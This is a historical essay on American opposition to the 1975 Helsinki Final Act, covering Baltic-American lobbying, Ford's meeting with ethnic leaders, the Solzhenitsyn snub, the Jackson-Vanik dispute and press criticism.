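At the hearing on 6 May, Derwinski asked Arthur Hartman, the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs, whether the United States would attach a statement to the document, or issue one publicly, making clear that "inviolability of frontiers" did not mean recognition. Hartman was not sure that the delegation would make one at the conference, but said his testimony was itself an official statement. Derwinski replied that letters and testimony to Congress were not enough, and that other governments needed to hear the reservation too.

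Derwinski soon found a better argument. Harold Russell, the department's lawyer on the negotiations, explained that the Western powers wanted to reserve their rights in Germany explicitly because some of the document's wording might look like a waiver, even though it would have no legal force. Derwinski said that the same reasoning called for a statement on the Baltic states. His argument seems hard to answer on legal grounds, and Hartman offered no good legal answer. He promised only to examine how the American position "might be stated more directly connected with the results".

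Earlier in the hearing, Derwinski had asked for a public statement stressing self-determination. Hartman cautioned that if the United States emphasised the principles it liked, the Soviet Union could make unilateral statements about the ones it preferred. The subcommittee's chairman, Dante Fascell, doubted that statements of principle would make any difference. He said that once a border was established, only armed conflict would change it, and nobody was advocating that.

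Algimantas Gureckas of the Lithuanian-American Community answered Hartman in a letter of 19 May. He was grateful for the assurance but thought that silence at the conference would undermine the policy, because "rights, claims and positions vanish when they are no longer upheld and reaffirmed". He predicted that Moscow would ignore some of its own promises and then, as an excuse, accuse the United States of violating the Final Act by continuing to withhold recognition. He argued that a clear statement at the outset would prevent this quarrel, in which Washington would have to restate its position on the defensive.

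Other groups asked for more. The Baltimore Estonian Society wanted the Final Act itself to say that the Baltic states were not part of the Soviet Union. A meeting of Lithuanian Americans near Chicago wanted the delegation to demand a Soviet withdrawal and internationally supervised elections, which no Soviet government of the time would have discussed.

The resolutions moved too slowly to affect the negotiations. On 16 June the Joint Baltic committee was still asking Fascell when his subcommittee would act. Congress restated non-recognition only after Ford had signed, with a House resolution in December 1975 and a Senate one in May 1976. By then there was no negotiating delegation to instruct, and the administration had accepted the resolutions' substance eight months before the House vote.

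Kissinger told Ford that the senators who had raised concerns about the Final Act realised that a formal Senate review would make the documents more like a treaty. Anyone who wanted the Final Act to have as little legal weight as possible therefore had a reason not to demand a vote.

### The White House meeting of 25 July

By July the White House wanted to publicise the kind of meeting that officials had tried to conceal in February. In a briefing printed by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger told Ford that Baltic Americans had launched "a major campaign" and that the State Department's repeated assurances had not stopped it. Derwinski had advised that an unequivocal statement from the president could defuse the issue.

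Ford received sixteen leaders and seven members of Congress in the Cabinet Room at 11:10 on the morning of 25 July, the day before he left for Europe. Besides the Baltic and East European groups, the guests included the heads of a German American society and a Lutheran insurance association, and the chairman of an Armenian organisation's board. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) summarises the meeting. Denis Clift, an official on Ford's side, took the notes and submitted them for approval a month later.

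Ford read his prepared statement, which included the assurance on the Baltic states, and the guests applauded. Kissinger was due to leave at about 11:20 for a press conference, so he probably missed most of the questions.

Mikulas Ferjencik of the Czechoslovak National Council spoke first. He said his people did not trust the Soviet Union and asked for a short message telling those behind the Iron Curtain that America was not abandoning them. Ford thought his statement already did that. When Frank Vodrazka of the Czechoslovakian Society of America objected that it did not address those people directly, Ford replied that "quite properly you can interpret it" that way. Paul Dargis of the Lithuanian American Alliance thanked Ford for his assurance about the Baltic states and asked him to repeat it in Helsinki.

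Andras Pogany of the Hungarian Freedom Fighters made the sharpest criticism. He told President Ford, "Your going to Helsinki is a disappointment to us and we are Republicans." He said the trip would give the Soviets propaganda and that Ford's statement, though fine, would never get through the Iron Curtain.

Mazewski agreed that people were upset and accused the State Department of "bending backwards" with the Russians. But the Polish National Alliance supported the trip with reservations, and he thought staying away would be "a greater catastrophe". Snyder records that Mazewski, who was also president of the Polish American Congress, wrote to Ford in strong opposition. He may have been gentler in person than in writing, or changed his mind that week.

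The members of Congress were friendlier to Ford. Clement Zablocki, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed telling the press that everyone present was "in accord" with him, although Pogany had just made clear that he was not. Dan Rostenkowski, recently back from Poland, reported that officials and ordinary people there were excited about Ford's visit.

Bobelis thanked Ford and expressed confidence in him, but warned that Moscow was paying for a communist takeover in Portugal. Dobriansky was "overwhelmed" by the statement but still expected Moscow to make Helsinki "a prime propaganda tool". He wanted Ford to keep repeating his own interpretation in response.

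The guests' main requests, and what came of them, were as follows.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the Baltic assurance in Helsinki | Dargis | Ford took it "under advisement"; his speech there did not mention the Baltic states |
| Address the people behind the Iron Curtain directly | Ferjencik, Vodrazka | Ford said his statement already served |
| Issue a conditional statement at the signing on free movement and self-determination | Mazewski | Ford said he would see whether it fitted his speech; he signed without conditions |
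| Make a similar statement at Andrews Air Force Base and in Bonn | Dobriansky | Ford left out the Baltic sentence at Andrews the next day |
| Have the American stations broadcast the statement | Mazewski, Dobriansky | Ford thought Voice of America could carry it, but promised nothing |
| Start Voice of America programmes in Belarusian | Mike Bachar, Byelorussian Congress Committee | Ford gave no answer |
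| Raise the case of Valentyn Moroz, an imprisoned Ukrainian historian | Joseph Lesawyer, Ukrainian National Association | Ford had already raised it and promised to follow up |
| Appeal to Moscow to withdraw its army from Czechoslovakia | Vodrazka | Ford said he would consider it |

The only request Ford had clearly fulfilled was the one about Moroz, and he had done that before the meeting. He also made an offer of his own, to include ethnic groups in the administration's regional policy meetings and to appoint someone on his staff to represent them. When the meeting ended at 11:55, seven of the sixteen leaders had not spoken, according to the notes.

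### What the campaign achieved

Derwinski's advice looked sound for a day. He publicly called Ford's decision to take part "proper", and Snyder quotes a later historian's judgment that the meeting "temporarily defused" the criticism from ethnic leaders. Then Ford dropped the sentence on the Baltic states from his departure remarks. On 29 July Ford's counsellor Jack Marsh wrote a memorandum, *Helsinki Trip* (Marsh, 1975), passing on Derwinski's warning that the omission had caused "repercussions among the ethnic groups". Derwinski wanted a public statement in Europe to repair the damage. Another congressman, Alphonzo Bell, wrote to ask for a statement at the close of the conference.

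The campaign's main achievement was to get the president himself to give the assurance on the Baltic states in public. Until then, the State Department had given it in letters and testimony. Kissinger's briefing describes the campaign as the background to the meeting, which is fairly direct evidence that the campaign had an effect.

Getting a president to repeat the non-recognition policy was a real gain, because the policy consisted largely of statements, together with a few accredited diplomats. It probably did not save the policy, since Kissinger was not proposing to abandon it. Ford went on repeating it or sending similar messages. A list issued by the White House (1976) during the election campaign includes messages to Lithuanian Americans in February 1976 and to the American Latvian Association in April.

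The Baltic groups did not get the reservation they had asked for, either in the text or at the conference. Every decision there needed the consent of all thirty-five participants, and the Baltic groups, unlike West Germany, had no seat. They had to persuade the United States to insist on the reservation for them, but it was attending mainly for the sake of its allies. The Baltic and other ethnic leaders also did not agree on whether Ford should attend, which made it easier for him to accept their applause and still go.

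Einertson (2026) argues in *Rippling influence* that the Joint Baltic committee mattered more for shaping how policymakers understood Eastern Europe over decades than for visible policy outcomes. This fits the events of 1975 well enough, but the claim is hard to test, because almost any lobby that failed to get what it asked for could say the same.

The campaigning continued after the signing. In late September 1975, representatives of East European émigré communities met in Strasbourg as the Conference of Enslaved Peoples of Europe. They timed the meeting to coincide with a session of the European Parliament to attract more attention. In *Appeal to Conference of Peoples Enslaved by Communism*, written at their request, Solzhenitsyn (1975) urged them not to let separate national grievances outweigh their unity. He also objected to people blaming "Russian" rather than "Soviet" rule. Some Baltic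 letter writers had blamed "Russian" rule when they wrote to Congress that spring.

Some of the campaigners in the United States came to use the Final Act. By 1977 Bobelis, who had wanted a disclaimer added to the Act, was testifying before the Helsinki Commission (*Awaiting the Belgrade Conference*, 1977).

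## Solzhenitsyn's warnings and Ford's refusal to receive him

The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn was far more famous than any of the émigré leaders, and the White House handled him much worse. By his own count, he had spent eleven years in the Soviet camp system he described in *The Gulag Archipelago*. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1970, and the Soviet government expelled him in February 1974.

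George Meany, the president of the AFL–CIO, invited Solzhenitsyn to address a dinner in Washington on 30 June 1975. An invitation about a year earlier had been unsuccessful, according to the announcer who introduced the radio broadcast *Words of Warning to the Western World*. Solzhenitsyn spoke to union leaders again in New York on 9 July and to members of Congress on 15 July. All three speeches appear in his *Warning to the West*.

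Meany was as firm an anti-communist as his guest. The AFL–CIO had refused to exchange visits with the official Soviet trade unions, and one of its two predecessors, the American Federation of Labor, had published a map of the Soviet camps in 1947. Solzhenitsyn thanked his hosts for both. The unions usually sided with the Democrats on domestic questions, so the White House could not dismiss the evening as a complaint from the Republican right.

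Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, which the Office of the Historian quotes, that Meany's federation had "carefully chosen" the date to help opponents of the conference. That is possible, since people expected a summit that summer, but Meany would have been guessing, because the negotiators in Geneva did not agree on a summit date until mid-July.

### The argument of 30 June

Solzhenitsyn spent only a few minutes of his ninety-minute speech on the Helsinki conference. Most of the speech was a history of Western dealings with Moscow. In the translation he approved, Solzhenitsyn (1975) listed what the Soviet government had done by 1933, the year Roosevelt gave it diplomatic recognition, including executions without trial, the taking of hostages, and a famine in Ukraine that he said had killed six million people. He went on to the wartime alliance, Yalta, and thirty years of what he called constant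 retreat, ending with the Vietnam truce of 1973. He described "détente" as only the latest name for a policy earlier called "trade" and "recognition of realities".

Solzhenitsyn used the conference to illustrate how Soviet negotiators worked. He said they conceded nothing for a long time, then gave way a little, and Western governments compared the new offer with the old refusal and announced that it was time to sign. After two years of talks, he said, a few women from communist countries could marry foreigners and a few journalists could travel slightly more than before. He put this at a thousandth of what people should have had by natural right before any negotiation began. He also said that repression had grown worse across Eastern Europe, but gave no figures. He called the agreement "the funeral of eastern Europe" because he thought the West was signing away half the continent in return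 for being left in peace.

Solzhenitsyn's account of history is uneven. He told his audience that the West had "silently recognized" the occupation of the Baltic states at Yalta, which overlooks the American policy of non-recognition. Nor had the West always conceded without conditions. In 1933 Roosevelt obtained a Soviet promise not to support groups working to overthrow the American government, and within two years Washington was protesting that Moscow had broken it. At Yalta, Stalin promised free elections, then broke that promise. These cases weaken Solzhenitsyn's claim that the West asked for nothing, but they support his doubts about whether Moscow would keep the agreements it signed, and those doubts mattered more for Helsinki.

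He also left out what the West had obtained before the summit, such as the Berlin agreement. His point about bargaining is stronger. Diplomats who have spent two years winning a sentence on family visits have strong reason to overrate it, and so do the politicians who must justify the time spent.

Solzhenitsyn urged the West to stand firm. Communist leaders, he said, took whatever they could and turned back when they met a wall. He cited Finland's resistance in 1939, the defence of Berlin in 1948, Korea in 1950, and the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. He said that none of the last three, in which the West had stood firm, had led to a world war.

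These examples are less clear than he made them sound. Finland kept its independence but lost about a tenth of its territory. The Korean War killed more than 36,000 Americans. John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis partly by promising not to invade the island and partly by promising, in a pledge still secret in 1975, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The examples do show that standing firm against a Soviet military move could work, but they are weaker evidence of how to get exit visas from a government that was not attacking anyone.

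### Détente on three conditions

Solzhenitsyn did not reject détente. He called it "as necessary as air" and the only way to save the earth from a world war. But he said a true détente would have three characteristics:

- **An end to violence at home as well as war abroad.** Governments would give up the weapons they used on their own citizens along with those they aimed at their neighbours. He mentioned dissidents whom Soviet doctors were injecting with drugs in psychiatric hospitals.
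- **A guarantee that the agreement would last.** The other side's actions had to be subject to public opinion, the press and a freely elected parliament. Until then, he said, "there is absolutely no guarantee".
- **An end to ideological warfare.** Moscow could not offer friendship and keep up hostile propaganda.

Taken literally, the demand for a free press and an elected parliament rules out almost any agreement with a dictatorship, since a government that met it would no longer be a dictatorship. It would have ruled out the 1972 limits on strategic weapons, the Berlin agreement, and the 1955 treaty under which Soviet troops left Austria for good. Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian chancellor, had been on the delegation that negotiated the Soviet departure. In the same speech, Solzhenitsyn mocked him for urging a quick signature at Helsinki.

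Solzhenitsyn did not apply the condition consistently either. He praised Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, for starting "a genuine detente" with Nikita Khrushchev through firm negotiation, even though Khrushchev answered to no free press or elected parliament. This suggests a more moderate reading, that the West could deal with an unaccountable government but should not rely on its word.

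The moderate reading leaves open what the West could rely on instead. In a country with a free press and parliament, journalists or opposition members may expose cheating on an agreement, and voters may punish the government for it. For some promises, a foreign partner can detect cheating from outside. Under the 1972 arms agreements, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite without relying on its press. But the partner then has to punish cheating itself, by building more weapons or leaving the agreement.

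The Soviet record on arms control gives some support to both sides of this argument. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, although Moscow did not admit the breach until 1989. The convention banning biological weapons, which came into force three months before Solzhenitsyn spoke, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in violation of it, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Solzhenitsyn's pessimism was justified where there was neither verification nor a free press.

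Western governments could check some of the Final Act's promises from outside, by watching for large military manoeuvres and counting the emigrants who arrived. But to learn that a Soviet court had jailed someone for his beliefs, they relied on people inside the country, whom the police could silence. Verifying the human rights promises from outside therefore required a little of the openness that Solzhenitsyn wanted first. Soviet dissidents later took on this reporting and suffered greatly for it.

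In his memoirs, Kissinger objected that Solzhenitsyn wanted the United States to "lead a crusade against Communism even inside the Soviet Union", but he did not answer the argument about guarantees. His objection has some merit, because Solzhenitsyn had rejected the idea of internal affairs and begged Americans to "interfere more and more". But Solzhenitsyn did not ask for war, and his practical requests were fairly modest: slow the concessions, stop selling Moscow advanced technology, and help people whom the Soviet state was persecuting.

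The newspapers made a fuller case against him. A *Washington Post* editorial of 4 July, which Jack Marsh's aide Rourke (1975) kept with his memoranda, argued that the first purposes of American foreign policy were to prevent war and serve Americans' own welfare, while Solzhenitsyn's purpose was to liberate Russia. The columnist Joseph Kraft added that treating communism as a single evil would deprive Washington of its best weapon, the chance to play China off against the Soviet Union. Both are good objections to basing foreign policy on Solzhenitsyn's principles. Neither writer mentioned the European conference, then a minor part of the story.

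### The refusal

Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Ford on 23 June to propose a meeting on the day of the Washington dinner. He pointed out that the Senate had voted unanimously to make Solzhenitsyn an honorary citizen. Strom Thurmond, a Republican from South Carolina, joined the request.

On 26 June Rourke reported that the National Security Council staff "would not recommend" a meeting. The staff apparently thought a meeting would be something of an insult to the Soviet Union, to which Solzhenitsyn remained "a burr under the Soviet saddle". Rourke could not tell how strongly the staff felt. The next day he reported that the senators' aides had taken the news calmly, and he was confident of "no adverse political reverberations".

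Helms telephoned on 30 June to protest. He said Solzhenitsyn deserved "the common courtesy of a 3-minute visit" when communists were in and out of the White House every day. In mid-July, when newspapers were widely covering the affair, Marsh asked Rourke to add a note to his June memorandum showing that Helms's own staff had told the White House to stop pushing for the meeting, and that Helms had then disavowed them. Marsh plainly wanted the note as a defence, though it may well be accurate.

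Kissinger's role is hard to establish. He wrote that he was on holiday in the Virgin Islands at the time, and that his deputy Brent Scowcroft, who knew his views, told him of the decision afterwards. He also dated the senators' request to 2 July, nine days after Helms's letter. CBS reported that Kissinger had talked Ford out of the meeting. The two accounts differ little, since Kissinger headed both the State Department and the National Security Council staff, and Scowcroft hardly needed to ask him. The historian David Tal calls Kissinger's reaction to the visit a "blatant example" of his "frantic commitment" to détente and the strategic arms talks (SALT).

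The White House's public explanation was that Ford was too busy to see Solzhenitsyn. The press secretary, Ron Nessen, said this on 1 July and repeated it the next day, when reporters pointed out that the writer would be in town all week. One of them asked how Ford had found time for two Soviet generals on the anniversary of a polar flight. The example was awkward because Solzhenitsyn had told the dinner that the flight, in 1937, was a show to distract Americans from Stalin's executions. Nessen then made things worse by saying that the president liked "to have some substance in his meetings" and that it was unclear what he would gain from this one. These remarks appear in the transcript filed with the White House's *Solzhenitsyn on Detente* (1975).

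Ford had also recently received the Cotton Queen and kicked a football on the White House lawn with Pelé, the Brazilian star, whose American club was paying him $4.5 million to promote the sport. On 11 July the columnist George Will compared Ford's treatment of Pelé and Solzhenitsyn. He wrote that Nessen had left out the important point, that "Brezhnev frowns on Solzhenitsyn, but not on Pelé". Will argued that détente had given the Soviet leader "veto power over the appointments calendar" of the American president.

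Will thought the snub had proved Solzhenitsyn right, and even some people who disagreed with Solzhenitsyn thought it strengthened his case. The Louisville *Courier-Journal* considered his policy towards Moscow dangerous, but wrote that the refusal lent authority to his political statements and suggested there might be some truth in them. Ford could have met Solzhenitsyn without conceding anything to his arguments. Turning him away and giving an excuse that nobody believed made Ford look as deferential to Moscow as Solzhenitsyn had said American leaders were.

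### Cheney's case for a meeting

On 8 July the *Washington Post* ran a cartoon about the affair, with a caption assuring Ford that it was safe to come out. The same day Dick Cheney, the deputy White House chief of staff, sent his boss, Donald Rumsfeld, a memorandum asking him to reopen the decision (Cheney 1975, in *Solzhenitsyn*). Cheney supported agreements with Moscow and wanted the meeting partly for their sake.

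Cheney believed that the refusal rested on a misreading of détente. To him it meant "nothing more and nothing less than a lessening of tension", but successive administrations had sold it to the public as something much broader. He argued that receiving Solzhenitsyn would show that Ford could sign a new arms agreement and "the European Security Treaty" without approving of the Soviet system. The Final Act was not a treaty, though newspapers made the same mistake. Cheney added that refusing was out of character for Ford, who was willing to listen to almost anyone.

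Cheney's most original claim was that the meeting would make arms control easier to ratify. Unlike the Final Act, a new SALT treaty would have to go to the Senate, where 34 votes could defeat it. Conservative Republicans were "the group most likely to oppose SALT II", and Ford would have to win some of them over, or at least keep them from organising against him. They would listen more readily to a president they trusted to see the Soviet Union as it was, and a short conversation with its most famous critic would be an easy way to earn some of that trust. Cheney concluded that the meeting might help relations with Moscow in the long run, even if it annoyed Moscow at first.

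This seems right, but nobody can say how much the meeting would have helped. Cheney named no senator whose vote might change. Those who objected to the number of missiles in the agreement would have kept objecting, and Helms could have welcomed the meeting and still voted no. Ford never completed a SALT II treaty, so the Senate never tested the idea.

Cheney's plan for handling Moscow was also vulnerable to leaks. He suggested sending Brezhnev a message that Ford meant no slight, and thought Kissinger could tell Gromyko beforehand that the meeting was for "domestic, not international, purposes". If that had reached the press, conservatives would have learned that the gesture was for show. In the same memorandum, Cheney complained about leaks from the last discussion of the subject.

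Max Friedersdorf, who managed Ford's relations with Congress, made a similar case directly to the president on 12 July. He was worried about the right wing on Capitol Hill and thought the affair was also hurting Ford with liberals. In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant (Friedersdorf) to President Ford*, he proposed making it an artistic occasion by inviting Solzhenitsyn to lunch together with the dancer Rudolf Nureyev and the cellist Mstislav Rostropovich, two other Soviet exiles then performing in Washington. With all deference to Kissinger, he wrote, if détente was "so fragile that it cannot stand a meeting with Solzhenitsyn", something else would bring it down anyway. Ford initialled the memorandum.

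### The late offer

By then Ford's staff had decided to back down. On 11 July Cheney had sent Rumsfeld a draft answer for Ford to use at a news conference in Chicago the next day, saying that he would be happy to see Solzhenitsyn if Solzhenitsyn wished. According to the *Washington Star*, no reporter asked about Solzhenitsyn, so an official took several wire-service reporters aside and told them what the president would have said. Nessen announced it a few hours later.

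Marsh and Cheney had meanwhile sent Nessen an urgent message about a proposed statement that would have discussed Solzhenitsyn and American–Soviet relations together. They thought it would be better to say nothing, and Scowcroft preferred silence in any case.

Kissinger still hoped to delay a meeting. "I hope you won't see Solzhenitsyn before you see Brezhnev," he told Ford on 13 July, and asked how Americans would feel if Brezhnev entertained someone trying to overthrow Ford. The president did not argue. He said Solzhenitsyn had been "pretty good on television" and that he thought the worst was over.

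The White House's *News Conference #268* (1975) records Nessen denying at the next day's briefings that Ford had changed his mind. He said the only question until then had been whether the president had time on 30 June. Reporters reminded him that he had ruled out the rest of that week too. He said he did not know what Kissinger had recommended, then corrected himself and said he did know but would not tell them. When reporters asked several times why Ford did not simply send an invitation, Nessen repeated that the president would be pleased to see Solzhenitsyn if Solzhenitsyn wanted to come.

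On 15 July Nessen told reporters that the White House had received 478 letters and telegrams in favour of a meeting and none against, according to the White House's *News Conference #270* (1975). Few people write to a president to support his refusal to meet someone, so the count is a poor guide to public opinion, but it does show how unpopular the decision was among those who cared.

Solzhenitsyn was on Capitol Hill that day. Twenty-five senators, including the conservative Helms and the liberal Democrats Hubert Humphrey and Frank Church, had signed an invitation to a reception for him. Ford planned to watch the launch of a Soviet spacecraft on television that morning with the Soviet ambassador. The launch was the start of a joint mission that Solzhenitsyn had ridiculed in his first speech.

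At his briefing late on the morning of the 15th, Nessen said that nobody had been in touch about a visit. A week later he said that the White House had arranged a meeting for 5.15 that afternoon, but Solzhenitsyn had been unable to keep the appointment. These statements can both be true if someone made the appointment after lunch, which would have given Solzhenitsyn a few hours' notice on a day when he was addressing Congress.

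On 21 July, five days before Ford's departure, Solzhenitsyn turned down the open invitation and attacked Ford for planning to go to Helsinki, which he called "the betrayal of Eastern Europe". The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. His remarks on the conference three weeks earlier had attracted little notice. Ford's refusal to receive him had made him a news story, so his accusation now reached far more people than the Baltic committees' letters had.

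Nessen replied mildly the next day in the White House's *News Conference #278* (1975). He said that Ford regretted the problems in arranging a visit, that the invitation stood, and that Ford hoped to see Solzhenitsyn before he left the country. When a reporter said that Solzhenitsyn seemed to have refused, Nessen answered that Ford still believed a meeting was possible.

The affair also hurt Ford among people who wanted to support him. Alexander von Graevenitz, a professor of laboratory medicine who described himself as one of the few Republicans at Yale, wrote on 19 July that the decision had "severely undercut" the president's defenders in the universities. He had been telling left-wing colleagues that they were blind to repression in socialist countries, and now the White House appeared blind to it too. One of Ford's advisers circulated the letter to senior staff on 25 July as a good indication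 of the political damage.

In August the White House denied a report, attributed to Ford's appointments secretary, that Washington had promised Moscow not to exploit Solzhenitsyn's expulsion. Officials said they had checked the records of meetings with the Soviets from the time of the expulsion and found no such arrangement. Ronald Reagan, Ford's rival for the Republican nomination, used the snub against him, and the party's 1976 platform praised Solzhenitsyn. In September 1976 Thurmond's office suggested that a bill granting Solzhenitsyn citizenship could serve as an "excuse" for a White House visit. Rourke doubted that Congress could pass one in time, and Ford left office the following January without receiving Solzhenitsyn.

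## Attacks from politicians and the press, and the White House reply

By late July 1975, complaints about Ford's trip had spread well beyond people with relatives in Eastern Europe. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington who was running for president, called the Final Act "one-sided" and said there were times when a president "ought to stay home". Ronald Reagan, who had stepped down as governor of California that January, said, "I'm against it." Snyder also quotes him as complaining that the trip had put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations".

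### From borders to détente

The Baltic groups had a specific objection, which Ford could partly answer with one sentence about non-recognition. Jackson and Reagan used the borders as evidence in a larger argument against détente. They argued that Moscow got its summit at once while the West got promises the Soviet government could keep or ignore, and that détente was to blame if it kept producing such bargains. A lawyer's reading of the clause on inviolability of frontiers could not answer this argument, which no longer depended on the clause.

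The *Washington Post*, which was not a conservative paper, had made a similar case in April. Its editors wrote that the existing order let the Kremlin "crack the whip as it will in East Europe" while exploiting the openness of Western Europe. Kissinger told Ford the same day that it was "popular for the soft line to be tough on the Soviet Union", according to the Office of the Historian. He meant this as a dismissal, but he was right that some of the criticism came from people who generally favoured negotiating with Moscow.

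One of them was George Ball, who had been Under Secretary of State under Kennedy and Johnson and was best known for arguing inside the government against the Vietnam War. Ball called the Final Act "a defeat for the West". He accepted that the United States would not start a world war over Prague, but he did not think its leaders should "drink toasts to the division of Europe" or bless "Germany's continued amputation". His point about the toasts is hard to answer, since nobody had forced Western leaders to celebrate. His point about Germany is weaker, because he was defending German claims more strictly than the West German government did. That government had accepted Poland's western border in 1970, and it had held out for the Final Act's clause on peaceful change.

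William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist and former Nixon speechwriter, called the summit "Super Yalta", bringing the émigré groups' comparison to a national readership. The label was unfair in at least one respect. In February 1945 the Red Army was still advancing and Poland's future was still, at least formally, open to negotiation, whereas by 1975 Soviet power had been in place there for thirty years. But readers could understand the phrase without knowing anything about the Final Act, and rebutting it took several paragraphs.

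In its 23 July editorial, "Jerry, Don't Go", the *Wall Street Journal* called the agreement "purely symbolic, and the symbol is one of Soviet hegemony in Eastern Europe", as Richmond quotes it. American negotiators had worked hard to keep the Final Act from having any legal force, and the White House was offering this as reassurance. The *Journal* accepted the point but drew the opposite conclusion. If the document had no legal effect, only the ceremony mattered, and the ceremony favoured Moscow.

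### Jackson's earlier success with trade

Jackson spoke with particular authority because he had recently forced the White House to attach a human rights condition to an agreement with the Soviet Union. Congress, and notably Jackson, often limited Kissinger's ability to direct détente, according to the preface to the official documents published by the Office of the Historian.

In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariff rates as goods from most other countries. Only Congress could grant those rates. Two months earlier, the Soviet government had begun charging educated emigrants a heavy tax, which fell mainly on Jews. Jackson and Charles Vanik, a Democratic representative from Ohio, proposed an amendment denying lower tariffs and government-backed credits to any communist country that refused its citizens the right to emigrate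 or charged them more than a nominal fee to do so. A president could waive the rule only after reporting to Congress that he had assurances of freer emigration.

Kissinger spent much of 1974 negotiating with both Jackson and Moscow. The first 61 documents in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* deal with Ford and the amendment, and all date from Ford's first three months in office. On 18 October Kissinger sent Jackson a letter setting out an understanding on Soviet emigration practices. Gromyko then wrote to Kissinger denying that any understanding existed, and in December the Soviet news agency Tass published the denial. According to the news agency JTA's *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*, the department stood by the October letter, and congressional leaders ignored Gromyko and went ahead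 with the trade bill. Congress passed it, with the amendment, that same week. On 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not put the trade agreement into effect.

Ford said a week later that he would work with Congress to remove whatever in the bill had provoked Moscow. Jackson said in a statement, reported in JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*, that this amounted to answering "an egregious Soviet breach of good faith" with "increased largesse".

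It is doubtful that the amendment helped anyone emigrate. Moscow stopped collecting the education tax in 1973, while the bill was pending, and about 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union that year. About 13,000 left in 1975, after the bill became law. The threat of the amendment may have helped emigration more than its passage did, though Congress had also put a tight limit on loans to Moscow, and the Soviet government had other reasons for changing its policy. But Jackson had shown that a senator could make an agreement with Moscow conditional on how the Soviet government treated its own citizens.

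Jackson could not repeat this with the Final Act. The trade agreement had needed a vote in Congress, so he could withhold a benefit by amending the bill. The Final Act needed no vote, and the benefit was Ford's presence in Helsinki. Only Ford could withhold that, so Jackson could only urge him to stay at home.

The trade dispute also gave him good reason to distrust Basket Three. Kissinger had put a Soviet understanding on emigration in writing, and Moscow had publicly disowned it within two months. Seven months later, Ford was about to sign Soviet promises on family reunification and travel, in softer language and with no penalty for breaking them. Jewish organisations also made the connection, and Snyder notes that they worried especially about the agreement's effect on emigration.

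### Editorials, letters and a missing poll

Most editorial writers sided with the critics. The *New York Times* called Ford's trip "misguided and empty", and the *Charlotte Observer* accused him of "a serious misjudgment". But one of Ford's critics, Aloysius Mazewski of the Polish National Alliance, told him at the White House on 25 July that the *Times*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report* did not understand the agreement.

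A minority of papers were more favourable. On 23 July, the day "Jerry, Don't Go" appeared, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a feeling "in some quarters" that the declaration was worthwhile because it set a standard of behaviour that Moscow could not disregard "without being called to account". This proved the most accurate forecast any newspaper made that week. The *Chicago Sun-Times* argued that critics were neglecting "the reality of Europe 30 years after World War II" and praised the achievement of getting the two camps to cooperate at all. Its argument defended détente in general and gave opponents of détente little reason to change their minds.

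In Snyder's sample of White House mail, 558 letters were against the agreement and 32 were in favour, so about 95 per cent of the writers opposed it. The sample does not show how many Americans opposed it, because people who are angry about a presidential trip are much more likely to write than people who find it mildly sensible, and organised groups had been urging their members to write since the spring. The count also treats all correspondents alike, including John Stang, commander-in-chief of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, one of the largest veterans' organisations in the country, who complained in a single telegram of a "gratuitous write-off of Eastern Europe".

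Pollsters at the time knew how to avoid these problems. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1974 Chicago Council Survey* polled a national sample of 1,513 adults on foreign policy in December 1974. In mid-May 1975 interviewers for TIME telephoned a representative national sample of 1,014 people of voting age. Only a quarter of them thought the United States should never again intervene militarily in another country, and the magazine concluded that the public was not turning isolationist after Vietnam.

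Neither survey asked about the Final Act, and no known national poll from 1975 did. The nearest substitute is Ford's approval rating. *The Promises We Keep* (Kline 2014), an honours thesis that uses Gallup's figures, reports that it fell immediately after the conference. But other issues also affect a president's approval. Unemployment had reached 9 per cent that May, and Ford was fighting Congress over oil prices. The fall therefore doesn't show whether the public was angry about Helsinki or had barely heard of it.

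The letters are better evidence of how strongly opponents felt than of how many there were. Opponents cared enough to write and most supporters did not, and politicians have good reason to notice that difference even when the two groups are the same size.

### Saying little, then explaining late

The administration had played the conference down for most of the negotiations, partly to protect public support for keeping troops in Europe. In 1971, 36 senators had voted for Mike Mansfield's proposal to halve the American force there. Ford was still worried about troop cuts on 28 July 1975, when he told Helmut Schmidt over breakfast that "the Congress may push again" with the conference out of the way, and that he expected it sooner rather than later.

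So the policy of saying little had a serious purpose, though Kissinger's low opinion of the conference must have made it easier to follow. The policy became a problem when Ford decided to attend. The administration had implied for two years that the talks did not matter much, so anyone who had believed it would wonder why the president was flying to Finland to sign the result alongside thirty-four other leaders.

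Snyder thinks the administration's most serious omission concerned the German treaties of the early 1970s. Moscow had obtained much of what it wanted on borders from West Germany before the main negotiations began, but the administration never got this across, so most Americans thought the Soviet Union was winning something new. Kissinger did say that "the borders were legally established long ago". This was his strongest factual reply to the charge of a giveaway, but it needed repeating for months because the audience had never heard of the Moscow treaty.

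Ford anticipated the main public objection to the agreement four months before he left for Europe. On 25 March 1975 his aide Jerry Jones passed a note from the president's outbox to Brent Scowcroft (White House 1975). In it, Ford asked how the agreement would affect relations with the Baltic groups, "who are so friendly and dedicated". They seemed to think it would confirm permanent Soviet control. "I recognize the facts of life," he wrote, "but does our sign confirm this in writing?" If so, he could imagine the Senate debating it "with great emotion".

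The White House gave the press its full explanation on 23 July, three days before Ford's departure, when two officials briefed reporters (White House 1975). One said that the treaties with Bonn had come first, that Western governments had insisted on human contacts, and that the document did not affect anybody's legal position. The other said Basket Three could be useful when a government broke its promises, because American diplomats could tell it, "you signed on to this document, you accepted these obligations", and ask why it was not living up to them.

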